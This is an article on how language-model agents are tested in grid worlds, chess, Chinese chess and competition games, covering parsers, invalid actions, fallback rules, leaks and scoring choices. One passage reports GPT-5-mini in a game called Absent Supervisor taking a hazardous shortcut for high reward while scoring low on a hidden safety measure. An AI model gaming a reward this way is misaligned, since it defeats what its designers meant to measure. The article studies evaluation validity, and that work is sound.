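# Unparseable actions and leaked solutions in grid-world tests of language model agents

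## How a language model plays a grid world and how it is scored

A grid world is a small environment made of cells in which an agent moves and acts one step at a time. Some cells are walls, and others hold a key, a box or a goal. Researchers have long used grid worlds to study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *BabyAI* (2018) describes MiniGrid, an open-source grid-world package. Each tile in MiniGrid holds at most one object, and the agent earns a reward only if it finishes its task within a step limit.

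Large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now play in the same worlds. The model receives the board as text or as an image and writes back a move, and researchers use its score to measure planning or reasoning. Replies that the software cannot turn into a move usually lower the score, while cues that reveal the solution usually raise it. To separate these effects from ability, researchers have to trace a move from the model's reply to the final score.

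### An example board

The following board is small enough to solve by eye.

```
#######
#A..#G#
#.#.#.#
#.#K#.#
#...D.#
#######
```

`A` is the agent, `K` a key, `D` a locked door, `G` the goal and `#` a wall; dots are open floor. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by entering its cell, and opens the door by entering the door's cell while holding the key. It may walk into a wall, which does nothing, but it may not try the door without the key. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave boards much like this one to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

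The shortest solution has ten moves: right, right, down, down, down, right, right, up, up, up. The agent collects the key on move four and enters the doorway on move six. In a slower, twelve-move solution, the agent goes down the left-hand side and along the bottom, moves up one cell for the key, then goes back down and through the door.

### The loop

The harness is the software that connects the model to the board. It shows the model a rendering of the state, reads its reply, runs the move and records the score. Each turn starts from a state that the simulator keeps in memory. For the example board, this state includes the agent's position, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open and how many moves it has used. The state itself is hidden from the model, which sees only the rendering.

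In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapt an older set of games called AI Safety Gridworlds. They show the same board as a table of integers, as text symbols and as a coloured picture, and give their models the text symbols. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a row such as `#######` may reach it as a single token, so Arghal and colleagues make every cell exactly one token.

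The choice of rendering may greatly affect how well a model plays. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one of these games. The model used up 200 to 300 actions and failed when it was given the board as raw numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 with a picture of the same board. This was a single trial, which is far too little evidence for Banwait's conclusion that perception rather than planning decides scores on this benchmark.

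The foundation draws the opposite conclusion. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. Both runs used the same interface, so the foundation argues that the format of the board was not what held the model back. But a handcrafted harness may well present the board differently to the model, so this result does not settle the matter either. Both results suggest that the software around a model can determine whether it succeeds.

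The model receives the board inside a prompt. The prompt in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) has four blocks: the task, a glossary of symbols, a table of actions with the required answer format, and the current status, which consists of the last move, a note on reward and the board. It includes no boards older than the previous position, because longer histories made the models loop. Some harnesses add an admissible-action list, which names the actions currently possible. Others give the model almost no information, and in *ARC-AGI-3* working out the rules and the goal is part of the test.

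The wording of the prompt can also change the score. In Boat Race, a game in which the agent should complete laps of a track, Çağatan and Zhao explicitly told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its score on the designers' own measure rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A sibling model with a longer reasoning phase scored 48.42 without the instruction.

The model answers in free text, often including its reasoning, and a part of the harness called the parser turns that text into an action. Sandfuchs and colleagues search the reply with a single regular expression (a text pattern), which can find the answer despite some extra text around it. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* states that the harness will run the last action in the reply. Under that rule, "UP is a wall, so RIGHT" moves the agent right, but a parser that took the first action would send it into the wall. Arghal and colleagues forbid the model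 to put its answer inside the backticks that mark a code block, while *LUMINA* (2026), whose tests include a grid world, requires them. A reply that is correctly formatted for one harness can therefore be malformed for another, even if it contains the same move.

The next step is to check whether the rules allow the action in the current state. If they do, the simulator runs it, updates the state and checks for success. If the agent has neither reached the goal nor run out of moves, the harness renders the new board and the loop starts again.

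### Good and bad replies

Suppose the harness asks, as that of Arghal and colleagues does, for a small piece of structured text with the action in it.

| Where the agent stands | Reply | What the harness does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | `{"action": "RIGHT"}` | Moves the agent one cell right | Good reply |
| At the start | I'll head east along the top corridor to the key. | Finds no action | Unparseable reply |
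| Left of the door, without the key | `{"action": "RIGHT"}` | Reads the action and refuses it | Illegal action |
| At the start | `{"action": "UP"}` | Runs the move; the agent stays where it is | Ineffective action |

A reply counts as good if it contains an action that the parser can read, that the rules allow and that changes the state, even if the move is unwise. A reply is unparseable if the parser finds no action in it. An illegal action is one that the parser can read but the rules forbid in the current state, and an ineffective action is a legal one that changes nothing. The unparseable reply in the table describes the right plan. The illegal action is correctly formatted, and the same text was a good reply at the start.

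Published tests define these categories differently. Sandfuchs and colleagues report a walk into a wall back to the model as invalid, while Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) count it as ineffective in *GVGAI-LLM*, a collection of arcade-style games. In Arghal and colleagues' test, a locked door acts as a wall. *RewardFlow* (2026) separates replies that do not parse from actions that the current state does not permit, while *ProAct* (2026) penalises both as one kind of invalid action. A well-formed reply can also name a non-existent action, such as `{"action": "JUMP"}`. The example's parser accepts only four words, so this reply is unparseable, but *GameWorld* (2026) puts calls outside the permitted set in a separate category. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) restricts "invalid" to actions that the environment refuses or does not recognise, which excludes moves that merely wander. Published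 rates of invalid actions may therefore not be comparable.

If the harness can't find a move in a reply, it can prompt the model again, end the game or make a fallback move. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses a fallback move.

### What a sound score requires

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for auditing tests of AI agents and names two conditions for those tests. Task validity means that success requires the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the recorded result matches what happened.

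If a test consisted of the example board and nothing else, a model that had memorised ten moves would pass without planning anything, and task validity would be gone. Outcome validity is harder to judge, because there are several reasonable ways to score the same run. Take the twelve-move route:

- In their main experiment Arghal and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent reaches the goal within one and a half times the length of the shortest path. On the example board that allows fifteen moves, so the route passes.
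- *SokoBench* (2026), a test based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, compares the model's answer character by character with a shortest solution. The route fails.
- *ARC-AGI-3* divides the number of moves of a roughly median human player by the agent's number and squares the result. With ten as the human figure, the route earns (10/12)², or about 0.69.

None of these scoring methods is wrong as long as readers know what it measures. A zero under exact matching means that the model did not produce the reference solution. If readers take it to mean that the model cannot solve the puzzle, the score no longer has outcome validity.

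The recorded reward can also fail to measure what the designers care about. In a game called Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini took a short path through a hazardous area and earned an average reward of 28.09, but it scored only 13.39 on a hidden measure that reflects safety. Çağatan and Zhao report near-perfect action validity for all their models, so invalid actions cannot explain the gap.

### Why grid worlds are popular

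The simulation costs almost nothing to run, since the ARC Prize Foundation built its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. But the foundation estimates that a full run of a frontier model costs tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, it stops the agent at five times the human number of moves.

A program can also check results in a grid world exactly. The example board has 34 reachable situations, counting position, key and door, and a program can list them all, so no human or AI judge has to decide whether the agent did well. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a grid and a list of changes, and the model must predict the final grid. A simulator then checks each of about 250 cells. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right in 95% of cases after one change and in 13% after 64. Answers in the wrong format score zero, so these percentages may reflect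 formatting failures as well as wrong predictions.

Finally, designers can generate any number of boards, and fresh boards make memorising harder. Arghal and colleagues made ten random boards for each of thirty combinations of size and wall density. Li and colleagues' 118 games are written in a description language that people or programs can use to write unlimited new games and levels.

Ordinary programs can play these games, so researchers can compare a model's score with that of a reference player, a program that is not a language model and runs on the same tasks. Arghal and colleagues use A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A scripted player is a reference player that follows a fixed routine and reads only what the tested agent sees. An oracle uses information that the tested agent does not get. Sandfuchs and colleagues hide most of the map from their models and place the results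 between those of random moves and those of an oracle that knows the whole map. Other players can still outscore an oracle. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) found that in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, a hand-written expert with access to hidden game state solved 90.3% of 134 games, while a simple script solved them all.

### Confounds, shortcuts and leaks

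A confound is anything other than the ability being tested that changes the score. The rendering, the prompt, the parser and the move limit can all be confounds. A harness that helps the model can be one too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark whose score reflected work the harness had done for the model.

A shortcut is a way to score well without the ability that the test is for. A leak is any channel through which the agent can get the solution, or a decisive part of it, without working it out as intended. For example, a file containing the ten moves is a leak if the agent can open it. A habit of going right and then down is a shortcut if all the test's boards happen to reward it, even though no solution has leaked. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), why a test fails depends on which shortcuts its set-up leaves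 open, not just on its subject and difficulty.

Unparseable replies usually lower the score, because a model that can find the route still loses a move or the whole game. Leaked solutions and shortcuts usually raise it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) likewise reports that access to answers inflates scores and rigid scoring deflates them.

Either effect can reverse. If the fallback move is "up" and the agent has just come through the door to the foot of the right-hand corridor, three replies of gibberish will move it to the goal. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench, a customer-service test. An agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests are impossible and doing nothing counts as handling them correctly.

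Cues can also mislead an agent. When Chen and Chen gave a trained agent a false location for the object it needed, its success rate fell by 26.9 percentage points. Arghal and colleagues gave their model a choice of two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same boards without the key. With about a hundred pairs of runs, that gap could be chance. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference between the paths would have done so in about half, and this difference is less likely to be chance.

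## How replies fail to become moves, and how often

A reply can fail at several points between the model's text and the simulator. The harness can record quite different error rates for the same replies, depending on how strict its parser is.

### Six failures and two parsers

We can compare two parsers on the earlier example board, with the agent at the start. The strict parser accepts a reply only if it is a single piece of structured text, such as `{"action": "RIGHT"}`, with one of the four permitted words in capitals. The lenient parser ignores capitals and layout, searches the whole reply for "up", "down", "left" or "right", and takes the last one it finds.

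| Failure | Reply | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action in the text | I need the key before I can open the door. | Finds no action | Finds no action |
| Several conflicting actions | `{"action": "UP"}` No, that is a wall. `{"action": "RIGHT"}` | Finds no action | Reads "right" |
| Wrong notation | `{"move": "right"}` | Finds no action | Reads "right" |
| Truncated output | Going right leads to the key and going down takes longer, so I will | Finds no action | Reads "down" |
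| Action outside the set | `{"action": "PICK UP"}` | Finds no action | Reads "up" |
| Legal action with no effect | `{"action": "UP"}` | Reads "up"; the agent stays put | Reads "up"; the agent stays put |

The lenient parser recovers the intended move from the conflicting reply and from the one in the wrong notation, though it gets the conflicting reply right only because the intended move comes last. It also returns moves the model did not intend. It extracts "down" from the reply that broke off while arguing against going down, and "up" from "PICK UP", where the model was trying to pick up the key.

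A strict parser's errors are easier to find than a lenient parser's. If a strict parser rejects a good plan, the log records a failed reply, and anyone who reads it can see what happened, but a move made up by a lenient parser is logged as an ordinary valid action. The choice of parser also shifts failures between categories. For example, "PICK UP" is an unparseable reply under the strict parser and an ineffective action under the lenient one. Illegal actions are less sensitive to this choice, because both parsers can read a correctly formatted attempt at the locked door.

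### Failed replies in chess

Detailed counts of these failures exist for chess and Chinese chess. The kinds of failure carry over to grid worlds, but the error rates do not, because a move in either game names two squares instead of one direction, which leaves far more room for illegal moves.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Black against an opponent that picks its moves at random. On each turn the model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, and the harness looks for one of these three commands by simple string matching. If the harness finds no command, the reply counts as a "wrong action", which this report calls an unparseable reply. A "wrong move" is a readable command to make a move that the rules forbid, which this report calls an illegal action. The models produced about 123 wrong actions and 75 wrong moves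 per 1,000 moves, so roughly three in five of these mistakes were unparseable replies.

Some games ended abnormally, meaning the harness stopped them before they finished by the rules of chess. On average, "too many wrong actions" accounted for 64.79% of these endings. Another 21.25% were errors such as timeouts, in which no reply arrived. In the remaining 13.96%, the model used all ten exchanges allowed for a single move without making one, typically because it kept sending readable commands that requested the board and the legal moves.

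Despite its name, the 64.79% category includes both replies that the harness could not parse and replies that asked for an illegal move, so the figure is not the share of failures caused by bad formatting. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that most failures come from models that cannot call the right command. The mistake rates suggest the same, but they include mistakes the model recovered from and don't show which ones ended games.

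The figure also describes older models, the newest of which date from spring 2025. They range from Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many are small, and some ran in compressed form on a single graphics card. The analysis covers 76 models, of which 54 had at least one abnormal ending.

The average hides large differences between models. Among the 44 models that scored above zero, failures to follow the instructions ended 71.9% of the games of ordinary models and 24.4% of the games of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Another 35 models scored zero, and all their losses were failures of this kind. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by using up its exchanges and 10% through wrong actions. By contrast, o3 at medium effort played 48 games against the random opponent and lost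 none by failing to follow the instructions.

Longer reasoning can also mean that the reply never arrives. Against a chess engine, o4-mini at its highest effort failed to answer within ten minutes in 8 of 30 games at one level. When Kolasani and colleagues raised the limit to an hour, it still failed to answer in 4 of 6 games. A log that records only "no move" would not distinguish these games from those in which the model wrote something unreadable.

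### Failed replies in Chinese chess

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduces XiangqiBench, which tests newer models on 119 Chinese chess endgames. In each endgame, the model can force checkmate, and a strong chess program defends. Twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, played every position three times in each of two settings, for 357 trials per model and setting.

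In the Sighted setting, the harness shows the board and the legal moves again after every move, and the model can try out a line of play on a copy of the board. In the Restricted setting, the harness shows the board once and then reports only the moves, captures, checks and remaining pieces, so the model has to work out the position from the history. In both settings, the model must put its command inside a marked code block, and it loses the trial if it makes too many invalid attempts in one turn.

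Invalid actions and missing commands ended 2.7% of Sighted trials and 27.6% of Restricted ones. Two models account for much of the rise. Mistral Large 3 forfeited 310 of its 357 Restricted trials before playing a move, and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 313. The other ten models averaged 14.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 0.3% of its trials this way.

These two models forfeited before they had to remember a board, so their forfeits are not evidence that they cannot do so. The Restricted prompt had misled them by describing the standard opening position of Chinese chess, while the first message showed the actual endgame. Chai and colleagues checked the moves that the harness rejected on the first turn, across all twelve models, and found that 70.5% were legal only from the standard opening. In the Sighted setting, where the prompt had no such flaw, the figure was 2.6%.

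The main kind of failure also differed between the two settings. In the Restricted setting, 1,178 trials ended because the model reached the limit on invalid actions, and only 6 because its reply contained no command to run. In the Sighted setting, where the models could see the board and the legal moves, 12 trials ended at the limit and 105 because the reply contained no command.

About 91 of those 117 Sighted failures came from one model, Qwen 3.7 Max. It lost a quarter of its Sighted trials this way but still had the third-highest win rate. A model can therefore fail to issue commands in many trials and still play comparatively well, and win rates alone don't show how many of Qwen's losses were unrelated to Chinese chess.

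### Malformed answers in grid puzzles

The clearest evidence on formatting in grid tasks comes from puzzles that the model answers with a whole grid instead of a move. In *ConceptARC*, a set of 480 tasks modelled on the ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether models solve these tasks by the intended rule or by a shortcut, but they also checked the models' answers by hand to see how much strict scoring had lowered the models' scores.

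Under strict scoring, an answer was correct only if every cell was right and the grid was in the requested format. Some models put brackets around the rows or separated them with commas or slashes. Beger and colleagues then rescored the answers, accepting these formats too. The table gives the results for tasks presented as text, without programming tools.

| Model and reasoning effort | Correct, requested format only | Correct, other formats accepted |
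|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| o4-mini, medium | 70.8% | 73.8% |
| o4-mini, low | 52.1% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 60.2% | 72.5% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that the format has no large effect on their overall results. That is fair for most of the models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Strict scoring had marked about one in six of its correct grids as wrong, and counting them raised its score by 12.3 percentage points, or about 59 tasks. This moved it from six points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to six points ahead, and close to the 73.0% that people scored on the same tasks presented as pictures. Ranking the two models' grid reasoning by the strict scores would therefore give the wrong order.

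The reversal depends on the set-up. With programming tools, accepting other formats raised Claude's score only from 55.0% to 59.2%, still just behind Gemini at 60.4%. When the models received the tasks as images, accepting other formats changed no scores, so the requested format does not explain why the main models got only 4% to 7% correct without tools.

Lenient scoring also has limits. A grid whose rows differ in length is wrong in any notation. In a few cases the model described the grid in words instead of writing it out, and Beger and colleagues still counted those answers as incorrect. Deciding whether a reply differs only in format or gives a different answer takes judgment, and a stricter or looser scorer might decide differently.

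### Moves that change nothing

A count of invalid replies does not include valid actions that have no useful effect. Li and colleagues try to measure these in their arcade-style games with the "meaningful step ratio". A step is meaningful if it changes the reward or visibly changes the grid. Walking into a wall, choosing to do nothing, and making moves that cancel each other within four steps do not count. An agent that paces right, left, right, left along the top corridor of the example board makes only legal moves, and each one changes its position, but its meaningful step ratio would be very low.

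OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had an average ratio of 49.71% across the 118 games. The other half of its steps included waiting and pacing as well as walking into walls, and waiting can be the right decision, for instance when an enemy is about to pass. The ratio is also a poor guide to success in single games. In X-Racer, GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 94.5% and never won, while in Surround it had 22.1% and won every time. A low ratio is better treated as a reason to look at the run than as a measure of how badly the model plays.

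Long stretches without movement are more informative. In runs of nine models on six games, Li and colleagues report an average of 137 consecutive "wall-bumping" steps in lost games and 14 in won ones. They describe agents that keep walking into a wall with a key on the other side. But their count includes every step on which the agent stays in its cell, even if it is turning or standing still. Lost games may also last longer, which would allow longer streaks. The gap is large enough that getting stuck is probably part of losing, but the figure does not measure how often agents hit walls.

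The same behaviour appears when models see images and receive explicit feedback. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 17 visual tasks, including two mazes. After each action the harness returns a text message, with separate messages for an invalid format and for a move that it could not carry out. Some models kept moving into a wall after being told they had hit it. GPT-4.1 identified this recurring mistake by labelling failures in the transcripts, so the finding does not establish how often it happens.

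When Wang and colleagues removed the written feedback from four tasks, including both mazes, the average success rate of all four models they tested fell. The models evidently use this feedback some of the time, and find it harder to notice a failed move from the picture alone.

### What an invalid move means

Researchers explain high rates of invalid moves in two ways. Some treat them as formatting artefacts, in which the model selects a move but fails to write it in the required form. Kolasani and colleagues lean towards this explanation, attributing most failures in chess to models that cannot call the right command. Others take invalid moves as evidence that the model has lost track of the state. Chai and colleagues explain the refused moves in their Restricted setting this way, and Wang and colleagues list repeated wall hits under "state mismanagement".

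The invalid-move rate alone doesn't show whether a model has a problem with the game or only with the reply format. Suppose two models each have a rate of 10% on the example board. One has no problem with the game but occasionally writes `{"move": "right"}` where the harness expects `{"action": "RIGHT"}`. The other walks along the bottom, passes under the key without collecting it, and then tries the locked door.

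Counting unparseable replies and illegal actions separately already helps, since an unparseable reply is very weak evidence about whether the model has tracked its position. An illegal action is better evidence that the model has lost track of the state, but it isn't proof. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes reverse up and down on the board. A model that does this may have chosen a specific cell to enter and still write "DOWN" for "UP".

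The timing of the errors also helps distinguish memory failures from formatting habits. A model that has to remember the board should make more mistakes as the game goes on, because each wrong belief carries over into the next turn, whereas a formatting habit should show up in the first reply and stay about as common. In the failed Restricted trials of XiangqiBench, refused moves rose only slightly, from 29.1% of the models' commands in the first quarter of a trial to 33.1% in the last. Chai and colleagues conclude that the models lose track of the state early on.

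That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The wrong opening position in the prompt is a simpler explanation for many of the early refusals. The figures also pool all the models, and Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 alone contributed more than 600 trials that never got past the first turn. Refusals fill these trials from beginning to end, which flattens the curve for the whole group.

The timing of errors can also mislead. If the harness redraws the board every turn, a model that misreads boards will make mistakes at a steady rate from the first move, just as a model that habitually misformats its replies would. In a long conversation, a model may stop following the formatting instructions, so its unparseable replies increase even though it still tracks the position correctly. A useful count would therefore list unparseable replies and illegal actions separately for each turn and compare only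 runs of equal length.

Chai and colleagues reran Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a corrected prompt and the same move format in every condition. When the models saw the board and legal moves every turn and could use all commands, the harness rejected 1.7% of Gemini's attempted moves and 0.3% of GPT-5.5's. When they saw the board only at the start and could not ask for it again, the rates rose to 6.9% and 3.6%. Since the format stayed the same, it probably doesn't explain the increase. This is the best evidence here that some invalid moves come from losing track of the state. However, the experiment covered only two strong models, on positions they had won before, and they lost the list of legal moves along with the board.

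The opposite experiment keeps the same player and repairs its replies. Kolasani and colleagues had a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family write the final reply after reading suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini. Against the random opponent, DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% alone and the combination scored 62.9%, counting a draw as half a win. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same arrangement, the score rose from 41.9% to 78.9%. No game in either combination ended early because of a bad reply.

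These gains support the formatting view, with two caveats. DeepSeek-R1 had lost 58% of its games by failing to follow the instructions. Counting those losses as draws would alone have raised its score to about 61%, so the improvement does not show that the model would have won those games. The added models may also have contributed some chess skill, although GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8% on its own.

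Each explanation therefore accounts for only some of the failures. Kolasani and colleagues saw models ask for the list of legal moves, receive it, and then choose a move that was not on it. Bad formatting and a forgotten position are poor explanations here, because the harness could parse the reply and had just supplied the legal moves. In a grid world, a model that tries the locked door may likewise have kept track of its position and its lack of a key, but not of the rule that the door needs one. A researcher could check by asking the model at that moment where it is, what it is holding and what the door requires.

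## What the harness does with a bad reply, and what that does to the score

Harness designers use several different rules for how the game continues when a reply contains no usable move. A player that never picks a wrong move, but whose replies sometimes fail to parse, can score anything from about 60% to 100% on the same board, depending on the rule.

### Rules in use

Some harnesses substitute an action for a bad reply and continue the game. BALROG, by Paglieri and colleagues, collects six games, including BabyAI and the very long dungeon game NetHack. When a model names an invalid action, BALROG's harness reports the error to the model, makes a fallback move and logs the event. The fallback may be to do nothing or to make an ordinary move such as "north". In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tic-tac-toe and other simple decision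 problems. Their harness plays a random action if it finds no valid one in the reply.

Other harnesses let the agent try again after a bad reply. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) studies which single move to change after an agent has failed, and one of its environments is a 5×5 grid with a key, a locked door, a gem and a trap. If the agent gives an answer that is not allowed, the harness prompts it again up to twice, and the extra attempts do not use up steps. WebShop, a simulated online store also used in the paper, has its own harsher rule that an action not on the current list does nothing and uses up a step. Liao and Liang treat the rules for invalid actions as part of the agent, alongside the model, the prompt and the settings for generating text, so on their view a score always reflects all of these together.

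A harness can also end the game after a bad reply, or choose an action for the player. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. Its four games are not grid worlds, but each has a different rule for bad replies. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide up to 20 troops among three battlefields. In the prisoner's dilemma, three players repeatedly choose to cooperate with or betray each other. In Codenames, players give their teammates one-word clues. In Secret Mafia, players with hidden roles vote each other out. The table gives each rule, with figures for the first and final stages.

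| Game | Rule for bad replies | Games with at least one error | Format errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two in a row lose the game | 16.5%, then 8.5% | 62.2%, then 89.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The harness enters "cooperate" | 0%, then 0% | No failures recorded |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game; other malformed replies may only cost the turn | 85.4%, then 38.6% | None recorded |
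| Secret Mafia | Two bad votes in a row eliminate the player; the harness silently corrects bad Detective and Doctor actions | 77.9%, then 50.3% | 82.6%, then 79.7% |

The share for Colonel Blotto rose because illegal troop allocations fell much faster than unparseable replies. Illegal allocations fell from 6.1% of games to 0.7%, while unparseable replies fell from 10.4% to 7.6%.

The zeros for the prisoner's dilemma come at least partly from the rule that turns a reply without a readable choice into "cooperate". That default can still lower the player's score, because a player who cooperates against a defector earns nothing while the defector earns five points. The competition's logs keep the original text of invalid replies, so a researcher could recount them.

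Designers can also subtract a penalty. *GameTraversalBenchmark* (2024), an early test of language models on two-dimensional game maps, included errors in a composite score. Schmied and colleagues penalise errors during training, subtracting five points for a reply with no valid action. However, models that play differently can get the same composite score. If a score is the percentage of boards solved minus one point per bad reply, a model that solves 60% with 20 bad replies ties with a model that solves 40% with none.

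Finally, a harness can leave failures out of the count. *MINDGAMES* discards any game in which a player times out. Under this rule, o4-mini's record in Kolasani and colleagues' chess tests would exclude the games in which it ran out of time.

### The same player under different rules

Suppose a player always chooses the right move on the example board, where the shortest route has ten moves, but each reply has a 5% chance of being unparseable, independently of the others.

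| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit at the first unparseable reply | 0.95¹⁰ | 59.9% |
| One retry, then forfeit | (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰ | 97.5% |
| Lost turn, with a limit of 12 steps | Chance of at least 10 readable replies in 12 | 98.0% |
| Drop affected episodes | All remaining episodes succeed | 100% |

Under the forfeit rule, all ten replies have to parse. With one retry, a step fails only if two replies in a row are unparseable, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If a bad reply uses up a turn instead, the player can still finish with up to two bad replies in twelve. The chances of zero, one and two bad replies are 54.0%, 34.1% and 9.9%, which add up to 98.0%. Dropping affected episodes gives a perfect score but discards about 40% of the data.

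The step limit affects the score as much as the rule for handling bad replies does. If the limit is exactly ten steps, a lost turn is as bad as a forfeit, and the score falls back to 59.9%. With fifteen steps, as under Arghal and colleagues' main criterion, the score rises to 99.99%.

Longer puzzles widen the gap between scores under different rules. On a board that needs 50 moves, the same player scores 7.7% under the forfeit rule and 88.2% with one retry. A researcher who plots forfeit scores against puzzle length would see a steep decline and might conclude that the player cannot plan far ahead, although it plans perfectly at every length.

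The retry figure depends heavily on assuming that failures are independent. If a retry after an unparseable reply fails half the time instead of 5% of the time, the score on the ten-move board drops from 97.5% to 77.6%. If the model always repeats the same unreadable text, the score falls back to 59.9%.

### When the fallback move makes progress

A fallback that moves the agent adds luck, which can raise or lower the score. Suppose the harness replaces each unparseable reply with the move "right". On the example board, that move is correct at four of the ten steps, and at the other six the agent walks into a wall and loses only a turn. With a limit of 12 steps, the perfect player then scores 99.4%.

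If the fallback is "up" instead, the score is 95.5%. "Up" is correct for the last three moves, in the right-hand corridor, but at three points in the central column it sends the agent back a cell, which adds two steps. Standing still gives 98.0%. The player and its error rate are the same in all three cases, so the four-point spread comes entirely from how well the designer's default fits the map. On a set of boards with the goal usually to the right, a "right" fallback would favour models that often fail to produce a readable move.

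Replacing each unreadable reply with a random move avoids always sending the agent in the same direction, but some of the random moves will still be correct. A model that never wrote a readable reply would score the same as a random player, which may well be above zero.

Logging fallback moves, as Paglieri and colleagues do, makes the problem visible. A researcher can then rerun the affected boards with a fallback that does nothing and see how many successes remain. Looking only at episodes without fallback moves is not enough, since those tend to be shorter.

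### Winning because the opponent failed

In games between models, a player wins if its opponent forfeits. The entry from a team called Corleone won about 73 of its 183 games of Colonel Blotto in the final stage of the competition. Its opponent forfeited in 71 games, so it won only about two of the 112 games that both players finished. It still ranked fourth of five in its division, ahead of an entry that forfeited nearly all its games.

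Secret Mafia has the same problem on a larger scale. The top-ranked small-model agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended 61 of these games. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, so there was little time for deception or deduction.

*MINDGAMES* proposes a warning sign for such leaderboards. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the median game that ends early stops before half the expected length, the ranking probably reflects which agents avoid errors instead of which have better strategies. These thresholds are a rule of thumb for a whole game, not for single entries. Colonel Blotto had errors in only 8.5% of its final-stage games, so it wouldn't trigger the warning, but nearly all of Corleone's wins there came from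 forfeits. Readers would also need each entry's record in completed games.

### The denominator

A percentage also depends on which attempts it counts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. These are question-and-answer tests, not games, but the counting problem is the same. In one task, the model has to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two parseable answers in 1,000, and both were correct. The benchmark's own scoring leaves out unparseable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100% instead of the 0.2% it would get if all 1,000 questions counted.

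Neither figure was a good guide to what the model could do. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and answer parsing, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

This was an extreme case, but large effects were common. Another benchmark, which asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, also drops unparseable answers. When Berriche and colleagues put those answers back and gave each the largest possible error, nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9 percentage points and a maximum of 85.4. That penalty is a harsh choice, so the new scores are best read as lower limits.

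In a similar case from the competition results, team Odyssean's Colonel Blotto entry forfeited 77 of its 79 games and won one of the other two. Its win rate was 1.3% of all games, or 50% of completed ones. The second figure is almost worthless as an estimate of skill because it is based on only two games, but readers couldn't tell that from a table that showed only percentages.

Replies can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the model's play or formatting. In BALROG's original tests, Google's interface flagged the prompts of a harmless text game as unsafe, and the Gemini models completed none of its tasks. Paglieri and colleagues counted this as 0% and noted that it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average. If the six games have equal weight, leaving that game out would raise the average by a fifth. A user who needs a working agent might prefer the average that includes the zero, while a researcher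 comparing reasoning ability would want the one that excludes it or, better still, a rerun.

### Bounds instead of a single number

Suppose a model plays 100 episodes under a forfeit rule. It solves 40 and fails 35 through its own moves, and unparseable replies end the other 25. Three summaries are possible:

- The overall success rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. As an estimate of planning ability, this assumes that the model would have failed all 25 interrupted episodes.
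- The success rate among parseable episodes is 40 out of 75, or 53.3%. This assumes that the interrupted episodes would have gone like the others.
- Without any assumption about the interrupted episodes, the success rate lies between 40% and 65%. The upper limit counts all 25 as solved.

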